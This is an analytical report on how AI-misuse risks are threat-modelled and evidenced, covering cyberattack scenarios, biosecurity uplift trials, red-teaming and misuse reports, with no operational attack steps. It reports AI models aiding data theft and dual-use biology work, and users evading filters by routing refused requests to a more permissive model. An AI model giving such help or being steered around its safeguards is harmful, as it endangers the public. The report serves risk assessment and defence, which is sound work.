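The nine scenarios cover every level of attacker but cover targets less evenly. Six have the same kind of target, and none has the kind that includes transport and the emergency services. Murray and colleagues also measure all harm in dollars for simplicity, though they acknowledge that cyberattacks can cost lives. An attack on an ambulance service might do modest financial damage and still be one of the worst on the list, so the choice of unit also affects which scenarios seem important.

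The expected-uplift rule is a sensible way to decide where to spend effort, but it limits what the results can show. In the models, AI available in 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues chose those scenarios partly because they expected AI to help, so the result does not mean that AI helps with seven out of nine kinds of cyberattack.

### Dividing an attack into stages

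Analysts often use standard lists of attack stages to turn an actor's aim and a victim, such as "ransomware against a small company", into a pathway with specific steps. The Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. In the online shop example, reconnaissance includes finding out who the operator is, delivery is the arrival of the deceptive message, and the actions on objectives are copying the card numbers and selling them.

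ATT&CK, from the American research organisation MITRE, is a more detailed catalogue of how real attackers have behaved. It lists specific techniques under 14 tactics, which are goals such as initial access, discovery and exfiltration (getting the data out). The tactics appear in a rough order, but an attacker can skip some, repeat others or take them in a different sequence.

Murray and colleagues chose ATT&CK because its longer list suits both an amateur's simple attack and a state's long operation. They decided against drawing a full attack tree for each scenario because they would have had to treat one computer network as typical of thousands, with little data on any single design, and ask experts to estimate far too many numbers.

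The analysts include a tactic in their model only if failing at it would stop the whole attack, and they treat each tactic as either succeeding or failing. This keeps the models small but loses some detail. Stealing half the files has to count as either a success or a failure, and they leave out steps that only improve the attacker's odds. If an attacker uses the same tactic several times, experts give one probability for all the uses together, although the second attempt is often easier than the first.

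How finely to divide the steps is a matter of judgement, and Murray and colleagues give reasons for both smaller and larger steps. Small steps are easier to estimate separately, and analysts can match them more closely to tests of what an AI model can do. But dividing a step can leave out some of what experts know about it as a whole. Someone who has been to hundreds of birthday parties may know roughly how often there is no cake without being able to list the reasons, and an estimate based only on questions about timers, dogs and power cuts would miss the other reasons. Experts may also picture different methods for each small step, so that their combined answers describe an attack nobody would carry out. Because the methods of the most skilled attackers are often unknown, the cyber study does not break their broad tactics down into techniques.

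### The steps that hold attackers back

Once analysts have divided an attack into stages, they can look for the stages that hold attackers back, where AI help could make the biggest difference. In the Google DeepMind study *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues aimed to find these stages. They analysed more than 12,000 real-world instances of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group.

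The 12,000 instances are attempts to use AI, ranging from looking up an organisation's staff to brainstorming ideas for a publicity campaign, so the figure is not a count of successful AI attacks. One of the sources Rodriguez and colleagues list covers known hacking groups' use of Gemini, Google's AI model. It would miss groups that used other companies' models or that nobody had identified.

Using this and other incident data, they chose seven typical attacks, including phishing, malware and denial of service, based on how common each attack is, how much damage it does, and how much AI is likely to help. Murray and colleagues later used the same seven to build their 560 combinations.

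To test their ideas about which stages are hard, Rodriguez and colleagues ran a separate survey. They selected 13 attacks since 2010 with exceptionally high impact, including the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020 and the WannaCry ransomware of 2017. Ten offensive security experts at Google estimated the working days and money needed to repeat each stage of each attack. The imagined attacker was a Google cyber expert of median skill who used no AI. Two experts independently assessed seven of the attacks, and for the other six, a second expert commented on the first one's estimates. The researchers converted working days to dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year. They defined a bottleneck as any stage that takes at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

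Weaponization was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks and took about 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and took about 19%. Exploitation was a bottleneck in only four, although Rodriguez and colleagues note that existing tests of AI models focus heavily on exploiting vulnerabilities. A tester who used bottlenecks to choose what to measure would give the earlier stages more weight.

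The 10% threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it has a practical meaning because AI can save an attacker at most a stage's share of the total cost. Making a stage below the threshold free would save less than a tenth, while making weaponization free would save over a third of the cost of an average attack in the survey. The averages are less reliable because they come from only 13 attacks. Without SolarWinds, the average cost of the final stage, actions on objectives, falls from $525,000 to $16,500.

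The estimates also describe skilled attackers. A stage that takes an expert an afternoon might be impossible for a beginner, yet it would count as a tiny share of the cost and fall below the cutoff. Many developers' thresholds concern whether a model helps people with little expertise, so the stages that hold beginners back are at least as important.

Murray and colleagues prefer to find bottlenecks by looking at probabilities rather than costs. Sending a deceptive message costs almost nothing, but most recipients delete it, so measuring cost would miss the difficulty. They also argue that probability works across more kinds of risk, whereas cost requires converting time, money and knowledge into one unit. They accept that cost may give a simpler idea of uplift, and they regard the two approaches as complementary. Both seem necessary for studying beginners, who may be unable to complete a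 step however much they spend.

### Wider searches and their costs

Touzet and colleagues describe publicly available scenario building as "not yet comprehensive", because it tends to focus on one kind of risk and seldom follows the whole chain from hazard to harm. Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, try to search more widely. They accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, so they use a classification of AI systems and their effects to sample from the whole range.

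The classification has four main categories: the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its "affordances" (the tools, access and surroundings that let it act), and the parts of society or nature that it could damage. Assessors take one item at a time, imagine it at its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and look for harms that this would make possible. Wisakanto and colleagues also call this "bottleneck analysis", but it is unrelated to the 10% rule. In the online shop, an assessor might imagine a model that writes perfectly convincing messages but is no better at anything else. The operator's password would be at risk, but a second proof of identity might still protect the account.

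Assessors can also examine items in pairs, since a model with modest writing skill and access to the staff directory might be more dangerous than either feature alone suggests. The number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable, as twenty items make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. For groups of three or more, Wisakanto and colleagues advise working from threats that people already know or can imagine, so even this broad search depends on someone listing threats.

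Murray and colleagues deliberately choose breadth over detail about each pathway, and would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. They acknowledge that a full assessment needs substantial resources and specialists from several fields, which can be prohibitive for smaller organisations or urgent decisions. Shorter versions are available, but they look at broader groups of features and can skip the interactions. Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios systematic but "potentially overwhelming". The published workbook was an early version in initial user testing. So far it is supported only by favourable comments from reviewers, which are weaker evidence than a trial showing that assessors who use it find more pathways.

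Chin (2025) takes a lighter approach in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describing six broad risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and geopolitical risk, along seven dimensions. These include whether anyone intends the harm, whether it comes from the AI's competence or its failures, and whether it develops linearly or through feedback loops. The labels suggest general countermeasures, such as checking who the customers are for intentional misuse, or investigating past incidents for unintended failures. Chin then draws a flowchart of causes and effects for one example of each risk.

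This takes much less work than studying hundreds of combinations, but one example cannot represent a whole category of risk. Chin acknowledges some subjectivity in deciding what counts as a hazard, and the labels on each dimension also depend on who applies them. For example, Chin describes the reach of harm from weapons of mass destruction as "internalized", meaning that it falls mostly on those directly involved, but many readers would say that the victims are the people who were not involved. Chin's maps are also qualitative, whereas Murray and colleagues divide their scenarios into steps so that experts can put numbers on them.

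### Pathways missing from the lists

Murray and colleagues report that experts need up to a month of part-time work to estimate the numbers for a single scenario. At a month each, one panel would take nearly 47 years to cover all 560 combinations. The group has tried using AI models in place of experts to speed this up, but for now analysts have to shorten the list, and any rule for shortening it can remove an important scenario.

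Rodriguez and colleagues chose their seven attacks partly by how common they were, and Murray and colleagues started from those seven and favoured common attacks again. An attack with no history could therefore have been dropped at either stage, although the experts who widened the list may have restored some. Experts also told Murray and colleagues that AI could bring completely new combinations, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving vehicles with an AI-powered worm (a program that spreads by itself). RAND's scale of attackers runs from hobbyists to states and has no obvious place for an AI agent.

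Murray and colleagues acknowledge this bias but argue that novel scenarios will probably be a fairly small part of the total risk over the following 12 months. That is reasonable for a short forecast, since most crime in one year resembles crime the year before. They made this argument in December 2025, so the 12 months are nearly over. Anyone who wants to keep using the nine scenarios needs to make the argument again with newer evidence.

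Pruning by plausibility is harder to defend. The realism rule excludes amateur attacks on critical infrastructure because amateurs generally can't carry them out. But the main worry about uplift is that AI will let people do things they could not do before, so a rule based on what amateurs can do without AI may exclude the cases that AI would change most. Murray and colleagues partly allow for this by looking for attacks that were previously impossible. They also paired small and large targets in the ransomware and infrastructure scenarios to see whether AI lets attackers take on better-defended victims. However, the attacker's level is the same within each pair, so the comparison cannot show whether an amateur could now reach a target that once required a skilled group.

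An analyst who judges each omitted combination separately and finds it implausible may still miss a substantial combined risk. Suppose each of the 551 combinations outside the final nine independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a serious attack in a given year. The chance of at least one such attack would be about 42% (1 − 0.999⁵⁵¹). The real figure could be much lower, because many combinations overlap and the nine scenarios are supposed to represent others like them.

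Murray and colleagues say they gave up some breadth for depth because experts could make credible estimates only for detailed scenarios. They therefore have no figure for total cyber risk, which they agree decision-makers would ideally want. Their limited breadth fits poorly with their statement elsewhere that the method is designed to map all possible scenarios "exhaustively". Wisakanto and colleagues chose broad coverage, with less detail on each pathway. They warn that a ready-made classification can anchor assessors to its categories and examples, and that no current method fully deals with risks nobody has imagined.

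Analysts can also miss pathways within a scenario. If an attacker has two independent routes to a goal, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). Analysts can add a "leak" term for routes they have not listed, which serves much the same purpose as Kaplan and Garrick's line for "other" scenarios. With a leak of 5%, the chance rises to about 23% (1 − 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9). Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero to keep their first models simple, but they acknowledge that the term is important and that they have not included every possible path. They therefore know that zero is wrong, and using it can only make an attack with several routes look less likely to succeed. Even a rough guess, labelled as such, would have been better than zero.

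## What each kind of evidence can and cannot establish

A threat model can list a pathway that no one could actually follow, so analysts of AI misuse look for evidence from benchmarks, expert red-teaming, controlled trials, reports of real misuse and historical cases. All of these can produce findings, meaning statements based on a measurement, a trial or a documented event. But each finding concerns only part of a pathway, and analysts have to cover the rest with judgements and assumptions.

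### The PPOu framework

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the problem into plausibility, performance and observed use. X is the AI system and Y is the malicious use. In the online shop, Y could be writing messages that trick the operator into giving up a password.

Plausibility means that X can do Y at least once. Testers mostly check this by trying to get X to do Y. Goldstein and Sastry suggest a safety margin, so that a model that almost manages the task may count as able to do it. This is because extra training or better tools can make a model more capable after its release. Evidence of plausibility doesn't show whether any attacker would use X for Y. For example, a scammer who already writes good messages may not need a model's help.

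Performance is how well, reliably and cheaply X does Y compared with other tools. In a 2023 exercise, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a chatbot to suggest four pathogens that might cause a pandemic. The exercise drew attention from policymakers and the press, but it didn't compare the chatbot with a search engine, so it provided no evidence of uplift. The shop could run a fairer test by including AI-written messages in a phishing exercise it had already planned and checking whether staff fall for them more often than for human-written ones. That test still wouldn't show which criminals would use the model or how the shop's defences would respond.

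Observed use refers to whether people actually use a particular AI system for a particular harmful purpose. Goldstein and Sastry recommend recording the exact use, the type of actor and the frequency. For example, analysts might worry that terrorists will ask a model to invent a chemical weapon, but find that they use it to plan the timing of a conventional attack. Observed use is direct evidence of intent, but many cases go undetected, and people may use the next model differently.

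The framework can reduce uncertainty only about pathways the analyst has already listed. It also deals mainly with people using AI, and only briefly with AI agents that act with little human direction.

| Evidence | PPOu stage | Link of the pathway it informs | What an analyst must assume to get from it to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Performance | The model's knowledge or skill at a step | An attacker can get equally good answers and act on them |
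| Expert red-teaming | Plausibility | Whether the model can help with a step at all | Less expert attackers can get the same help, and it improves on what they already have |
| Controlled uplift trials | Performance | How much the model helps people with the tested steps | Attackers resemble the participants, and no untested step stops them |
| Reports of real misuse | Observed use | Who tries what | The AI made a difference, and an unfinished attempt would have continued |
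| Historical cases | None, though they help analysts choose Y | Motives, obstacles and results in past attacks | The same obstacles and motives apply today |

### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks. The Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, has difficult questions about experiments that have gone wrong. The leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1%, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

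A high score on a troubleshooting test is good evidence that the model knows a lot about troubleshooting. To infer a risk of harm from that score, an analyst has to assume that an attacker would know what to ask, notice a wrong answer, obtain the materials and do the physical work. The score can also overstate what the model knows. Goldstein and Sastry point out that a model may have seen the answers in training, or may exploit a quirk of the test, such as correct options that tend to be longer than wrong ones.

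*ABC-Bench* (2026) removes some of these assumptions. It tests AI agents on multi-step tasks that combine biology with software, and leading models match or exceed human experts on these tasks. In one laboratory demonstration, a model wrote and ran instructions for a robot that successfully joined pieces of DNA. The robot did the handling that a novice might have got wrong, but an attacker would need access to such a robot.

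In the past, low scores on biology benchmarks helped developers rule out risks. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, so METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that benchmarks alone are no longer enough.

### Expert red-teaming

In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from a model. One success proves that the model can give such help. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) value red-teaming for this "existence proof". They add that red-teaming cannot by itself show that a model gives non-experts in general more help than public tools do. For example, an expert who asks for a plan 50 times and gets one that would work can recognise it, but a novice with the same 50 answers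 might follow any of the other 49.

A failure is harder to interpret because testers who get nothing dangerous out of a model cannot be sure that it lacks dangerous capabilities. Goldstein and Sastry call this the "capability elicitation problem". In one study, putting "Take a deep breath" before a request improved a model's performance. A negative result is more convincing if testers also trained the model to do the task and it still failed.

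How much a test establishes also depends on who ran it. A company's own staff know its models best, but they may feel pressure to get a product released. Outside specialists may know more about weapons or crime, though a company may require them to sign a confidentiality agreement. A reader who sees only "experts found no serious problem" needs to know who the experts were, how long they tested and what they were free to report.

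### Trials that end with a written plan

A controlled uplift trial compares people who have an AI model with similar people who don't. It is the only one of the five kinds of evidence that measures uplift directly. In the easiest version, participants write a plan and experts grade it.

Gupta and colleagues, who work at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, compared three groups of people with a little relevant education. One group planned an attack with only the internet, and another used an AI model from the start. The third used only the internet on the first day, then revised the plan with AI on the second. This let the researchers estimate separately how much AI helps people create a plan and how much it helps them improve one. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. They rated some AI-assisted plans as equivalent to expert instruction, but the researchers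 confirmed substantial uplift only for radiological weapons.

Those two results are compatible, because a plan can be good without being much better than the internet-only group's plans. However, nobody revised a plan without AI, so the estimate for revised plans may include some improvement that came from the extra day rather than from AI.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller trial comparing novices who used its model, Beam, with novices who used Kimi K3. That comparison is relevant to Beam's marginal risk but cannot show how much either model adds to an internet search. Reflection acknowledges that the results were not statistically significant. The trial also involved no laboratory work, so it did not test practical skill, access to materials or whether the plans would succeed.

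### A trial in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested 153 novices in a working laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The participants worked in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Four-fifths were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

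The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use AI. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered at the time, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. They ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. GPT-5 was added about two weeks before the study ended.

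Participants worked alone on five tasks: measuring small amounts of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together these tasks stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The laboratory was fully equipped, but participants received only goals and safety training, with no instructions. The people who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

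The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group did so.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24–2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
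| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| All three core tasks, estimated from pooled results | | | 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69–2.35) |
| A typical task of this kind, estimated from pooled results | | | 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74–2.62) |

The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, so 1 means no difference. The interval for the main outcome is very wide, compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

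The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant when all participants were included. The difference in growing cells became significant when the researchers looked only at people who had attended at least 35 sessions. That result deserves some caution because the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, and the people who dropped out may differ between the two groups.

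So few people finished the tasks that Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five in a statistical model. Given the model's assumptions, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than a preregistered outcome with the same numbers would be.

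A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and the group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. This intermediate progress could matter for an attacker who has more than eight weeks.

The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the low rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore good evidence against very large uplift from mid-2025 models, but much weaker evidence against moderate uplift.

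The trial also tested only part of a pathway. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project, so a real attacker would face obstacles that the participants did not. But an attacker could also work longer hours and keep trying for a year. According to METR's article, by a co-author of the trial, nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effects of AI outside them.

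Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the trial's results. Their median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it, so the results surprised most of them. Even so, learning the results changed their estimates of harm only slightly. Among the 65 who answered again, the median probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 did not change their answer. When the forecasters imagined a future trial in which AI made success five times as likely, their median estimate rose only to 0.7%. They evidently thought that a lack of laboratory skill was just one of several obstacles to a novice causing an outbreak.

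### Why later models may have a different effect

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate or applying it to models with better tools. METR notes that companies launched four new frontier models during the trial. People are also getting more practice with AI. 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model work out what had gone wrong. The evidence on whether better use would have mattered is mixed, since people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

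The best reason to expect a different result comes from the participants' conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the DNA task with colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right materials but only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that most had failed at the hands-on work.

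However, many of the 56 had asked for several materials, only some of which were right. According to their notebooks, only 29 used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56). The rate for novices in general may be lower, because people who choose the right materials may also be better at laboratory work.

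The models had often given bad advice about these choices, which need only a computer. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, which removes one known cause of failure. Another trial would be needed to show whether more novices would now finish the whole sequence. The forecasters did not expect a dramatic change. After seeing the 2025 results, they predicted a median success rate of 7% with AI if somebody repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

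Novices gain far more from AI when the work stays on a computer. Across eight sets of such tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. That study does not establish the effect on physical laboratory work. An analyst could use it for the planning steps of a pathway but would need evidence like the laboratory trial for the rest.

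### Reports of real misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven harm areas: cyberattacks, covert influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, misuse of biology, work on conventional weapons, and distillation. Distillation, which is training one model on another's answers, can be legitimate, but here Anthropic uses the term for covert, large-scale copying of its models' abilities.

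For some crimes, a report of actual misuse covers most of the pathway to harm. In one of the cyber cases, criminals using Claude took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company and published it to demand a ransom. The case shows that the attackers were willing to carry out the attack, which an analyst would otherwise have to assume. The uplift is less certain, because Anthropic judges it by the speed, scale and depth of an operation and cannot observe the same criminals attacking the same company without AI.

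The biological cases are much harder to interpret. The company describes five, and does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm:

- Filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The applicants seemed to be civilians, but the work would take place at a military institute.
- A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters kept this work on the company's weaker models, and Anthropic judged that they gave limited, mostly clerical help.
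- Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application about poxviruses in around an hour. The project aimed to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help somebody keep one dangerous.
- A researcher built a collection of animal venoms and a system for designing new versions of them. The stated goal was medicines such as painkillers, but the system could also produce harmful compounds.
- Another researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme, and told Claude to describe the substances vaguely in progress reports.

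All five projects could have produced medicines, vaccines or early warnings of a natural outbreak. Anthropic argues that openly malicious requests tend to come from unsophisticated people, and that skilled actors make their work look respectable. This may well be true, and it would make a respectable appearance weak evidence of innocence, but it would not make it evidence of guilt. The researchers, or the services they used, had also evaded Anthropic's controls. Scientists in a country where the company does not offer Claude have to do this to use it at all, even for harmless work, so the evasion is little evidence of harmful intent.

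The military institute and the deliberately vague reports point more specifically to danger, though neither is conclusive. Anthropic considers the cases evidence that state-linked researchers are using its models for work with possible military applications, but it does not claim that Claude is about to cause a biological attack. To conclude that these cases would lead to harm, an analyst would have to assume a hostile purpose, a substantial contribution from the AI and success at every later step.

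### What one company's cases imply about frequency

The five biological cases are very weak evidence of how common such work is. If Anthropic detected half of all similar projects on its platform, five would imply a total of ten, but if it detected one in a hundred, five would imply 500. Even the starting figure is wrong for this calculation, because Anthropic chose the five cases as illustrations and they are not a count of all it found. It states that the cases throughout the report "aren't typical misuse".

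Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential, meaning the work could help or harm. The count is closer to a rate because it covers a defined period and group of users. But it includes all research projects, most of them harmless, and multiplying it by 12 would not give an annual total, since many projects last longer than a month.

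A company's safeguards also affect how much misuse it sees. In the mosquito-borne virus case, the people running the service learned to send another company's more permissive model the requests that Claude would refuse. If many services did this, Anthropic would record less misuse while the total stayed the same. Its count could also rise because its investigators had improved. Goldstein and Sastry warn that undetected cases may differ systematically from detected ones. If they do, collecting more detected cases can make the bias worse. Careful attackers are probably underrepresented in any such collection.

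A company's cases can still establish a minimum. At least one group of criminals has used Claude to steal data on a large scale, and at least some researchers at state-linked institutions want access to American models badly enough to disguise where they are. An analyst who had assumed that nobody would try these things should change the threat model, even without knowing how many people try them.

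### Historical cases

Past attacks and weapons programmes are evidence about whole pathways, from motive to result, including steps that no ethical experiment could test. They can also correct analysts' assumptions about who will misuse a technology and why. Goldstein and Sastry recount that in the 1980s, US government analysts feared that public encryption code would let the Soviets break into American networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide from the police.

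Anthropic uses the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme to explain why its biological cases are so difficult. The programme employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work. A scientist may therefore be sincere about the purpose of a project and still be wrong. The case shows that a state can hide a weapons programme from its own staff, but not that any particular scientist today is likely to work in one.

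The rarity of past biological attacks is hard to interpret because it has several possible causes. Few people may have wanted to carry one out, many may have tried and failed, or governments may have kept some attempts secret. AI would matter most if lack of ability was the main obstacle. For example, doubling the success rate would add one attack if ten groups had tried and one had succeeded, but would add none if no group had tried.

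### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Ability includes tacit knowledge, which is skill that written instructions do not convey. A beginner who has memorised a good explanation of how to ride a bicycle will still fall off. If making a biological weapon depends on this kind of skill, an AI model that gives perfect instructions may be much less dangerous than its benchmark scores suggest.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, distinguish three meanings of “tacit knowledge”: expert judgement that somebody could write down but usually doesn't, physical skill such as muscle memory, and know-how spread across a team. These also take different amounts of time to learn, from days for simple manual techniques with a supervisor (weeks without one) to years for diagnosing a completely new kind of failure.

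There is a reasonable case that tacit knowledge matters a great deal. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* lists tacit knowledge and specialised expertise among the most important historical barriers to biological weapons. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what careful work looks like. Over the weeks, people who used AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it increasingly believed it would have helped them. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know which follow-up questions to ask or when an answer is wrong, and better instructions only partly solve that problem.

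*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier. Brent and McKelvey examine the case of a Norwegian extremist who did complex chemical work to build a bomb, along with past efforts to document how to produce viruses. From these examples they identify elements of success in technical projects that a language model can describe in words. They also held conversations with three models from 2024 and report that the models gave accurate guidance on producing a virus. They conclude that AI could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

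The Norwegian case refutes the claim that a lack of tacit knowledge always stops an amateur. It cannot show how often that lack stops amateurs, because that would require knowing about the people who tried and failed. Chemistry may also be a poor guide to biology. The conversations establish plausibility in Goldstein and Sastry's sense, since accurate instructions are one link in a pathway, but they do not show that a novice could carry the instructions out. The later laboratory trial tested that more directly, with newer models, and found no significant increase in success. But its participants were paid volunteers who had eight weeks, while Brent and McKelvey worry about people with a strong motive and perhaps much more time.

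The trial also gave some support to sceptics of tacit knowledge. Growing cells requires sterile technique and an eye for healthy cells, which people traditionally learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group succeeded. The reanalysis of the DNA task found that bad advice led to many failures that had looked like a lack of practical skill.

Jia and colleagues take a position between the two. They accept that expert judgement is a barrier but argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, which many people can learn. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students enter a well-known competition in engineered biology each year. Most of those students had teachers and working laboratories, so the numbers are better evidence of what people can learn with support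 than of what someone could learn alone.

Much of the disagreement is about which skills a dangerous pathway requires, and researchers have good reasons not to publish a detailed answer. A threat model can still be more precise than "the attacker would lack tacit knowledge", which is too vague to check. For example, an analyst could write that a novice would need at least a year to learn a particular step, an assumption that a trial could prove wrong.

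## How assumptions are written down and tracked

A trial can disprove an analyst's assumption, but nobody will correct the threat model unless they know it contains that assumption. Assumptions can be hard to find. Anthropic, for instance, spreads its assumptions across several sections of its *Risk Report*, where they are mixed with test results and opinions. US intelligence agencies have written rules for keeping these kinds of statements separate, and software engineers have tried lists and templates.

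### The US intelligence standard

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies produced an estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes that used confidence language without explaining it. The analysis was flawed, and the search for the weapons after the 2003 invasion failed. According to the National Intelligence University, this estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to require checks on how analysts express uncertainty. The agencies put the requirement into Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007. The current version is *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies.

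Analysts must distinguish the information they received from their own assumptions and judgements. ODNI defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument", and judgements as conclusions based on information, analysis and assumptions. Information can include an informant's unconfirmed story, so analysts must also describe how good their sources are.

For the online shop, an analyst might write: "Since 12% of operators fell for a test message, a crook has about a 12% chance of getting our operator's password." This sounds like a measurement, but it combines three statements:

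- Finding: in an exercise at 100 similar shops, 12 operators typed their passwords into a fake page.
- Assumption: real crooks write messages about as convincing as those in the exercise, and our operator is about as careful as the others.
- Judgement: a crook who tries this on our shop has about a 12% chance of success.

A reader who knows that criminals have since started using a better AI model can see that the finding still stands but the assumption is out of date.

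ODNI requires analysts to state an assumption only when it is the "linchpin" of an argument or bridges an important gap in the information. They should also explain how the judgement would change if the assumption is wrong and, where appropriate, identify "indicators", which are observations that would change the judgement.

The likelihood of an event is separate from the analyst's confidence in the basis for the estimate, and ODNI forbids analysts to state both in the same sentence. Each likelihood term has a fixed range, such as 55–80% for "likely" and 5–20% for "very unlikely". The shop's analyst could write that a break-in this year is very unlikely, then add in a separate sentence that confidence is low because only three similar shops share their records. The scale is less useful for catastrophic misuse because its lowest range is 1–5%, and the forecasters who saw the results of the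 2025 laboratory trial put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.2%.

ODNI leaves it to analysts to decide how to find their assumptions. One technique is the "key assumptions check" from structured analysis, a family of step-by-step methods for countering analysts' biases. A team writes down its main conclusion, lists what must be true for it to hold, and asks why it believes each item and when that item might fail. Suppose the shop's team concludes that a second proof of identity will stop the crook. This is true only if the site asks for a code at every login and the operator never reads the code out to a caller. The team can check the site's settings, but it may have no evidence about what the operator would do on the phone.

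### 640 assumptions about one system

Books on software threat modelling also advise engineers to record their assumptions, but give little guidance on how. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) examined what people write in practice, using 640 assumptions from 96 threat models of the same system. Master's students made 91 of the models, which contained 602 assumptions, and five experienced practitioners made the other five, which contained 38.

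The system was a real industrial service that produces documents such as invoices and payslips and delivers them by email, online banking or post. The students already knew it from a course project. They attended a lecture on STRIDE, received a diagram of how data moved through the part that delivers documents, and worked on paper for two and a half hours. To save time, they left out two of the six STRIDE categories, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Each student listed threats and wrote assumptions on a separate sheet.

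Van Landuyt and Joosen classified the assumptions using nine measures, which covered what each assumption did in the threat model, how closely it depended on the system, and how specific it was to security. Two experts separately made the classifications that required judgement, then discussed their disagreements. Software handled simpler tasks, such as counting references to parts of the diagram.

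| What the assumption did | Students (602) | Experts (38) |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded a threat | 58.3% | 73.7% |
| Explained why a threat was included | 23.9% | 18.4% |
| Affected a threat's priority | 15.8% | 2.6% |
| Unclear | 2.0% | 5.3% |

Participants used most of the assumptions to rule out threats. For example, assuming that "encryption keys are stored safely" removed every threat that begins with a stolen key. About 40% of all the assumptions were that a particular security measure was in place. If that measure was missing, the threat model omitted a real threat.

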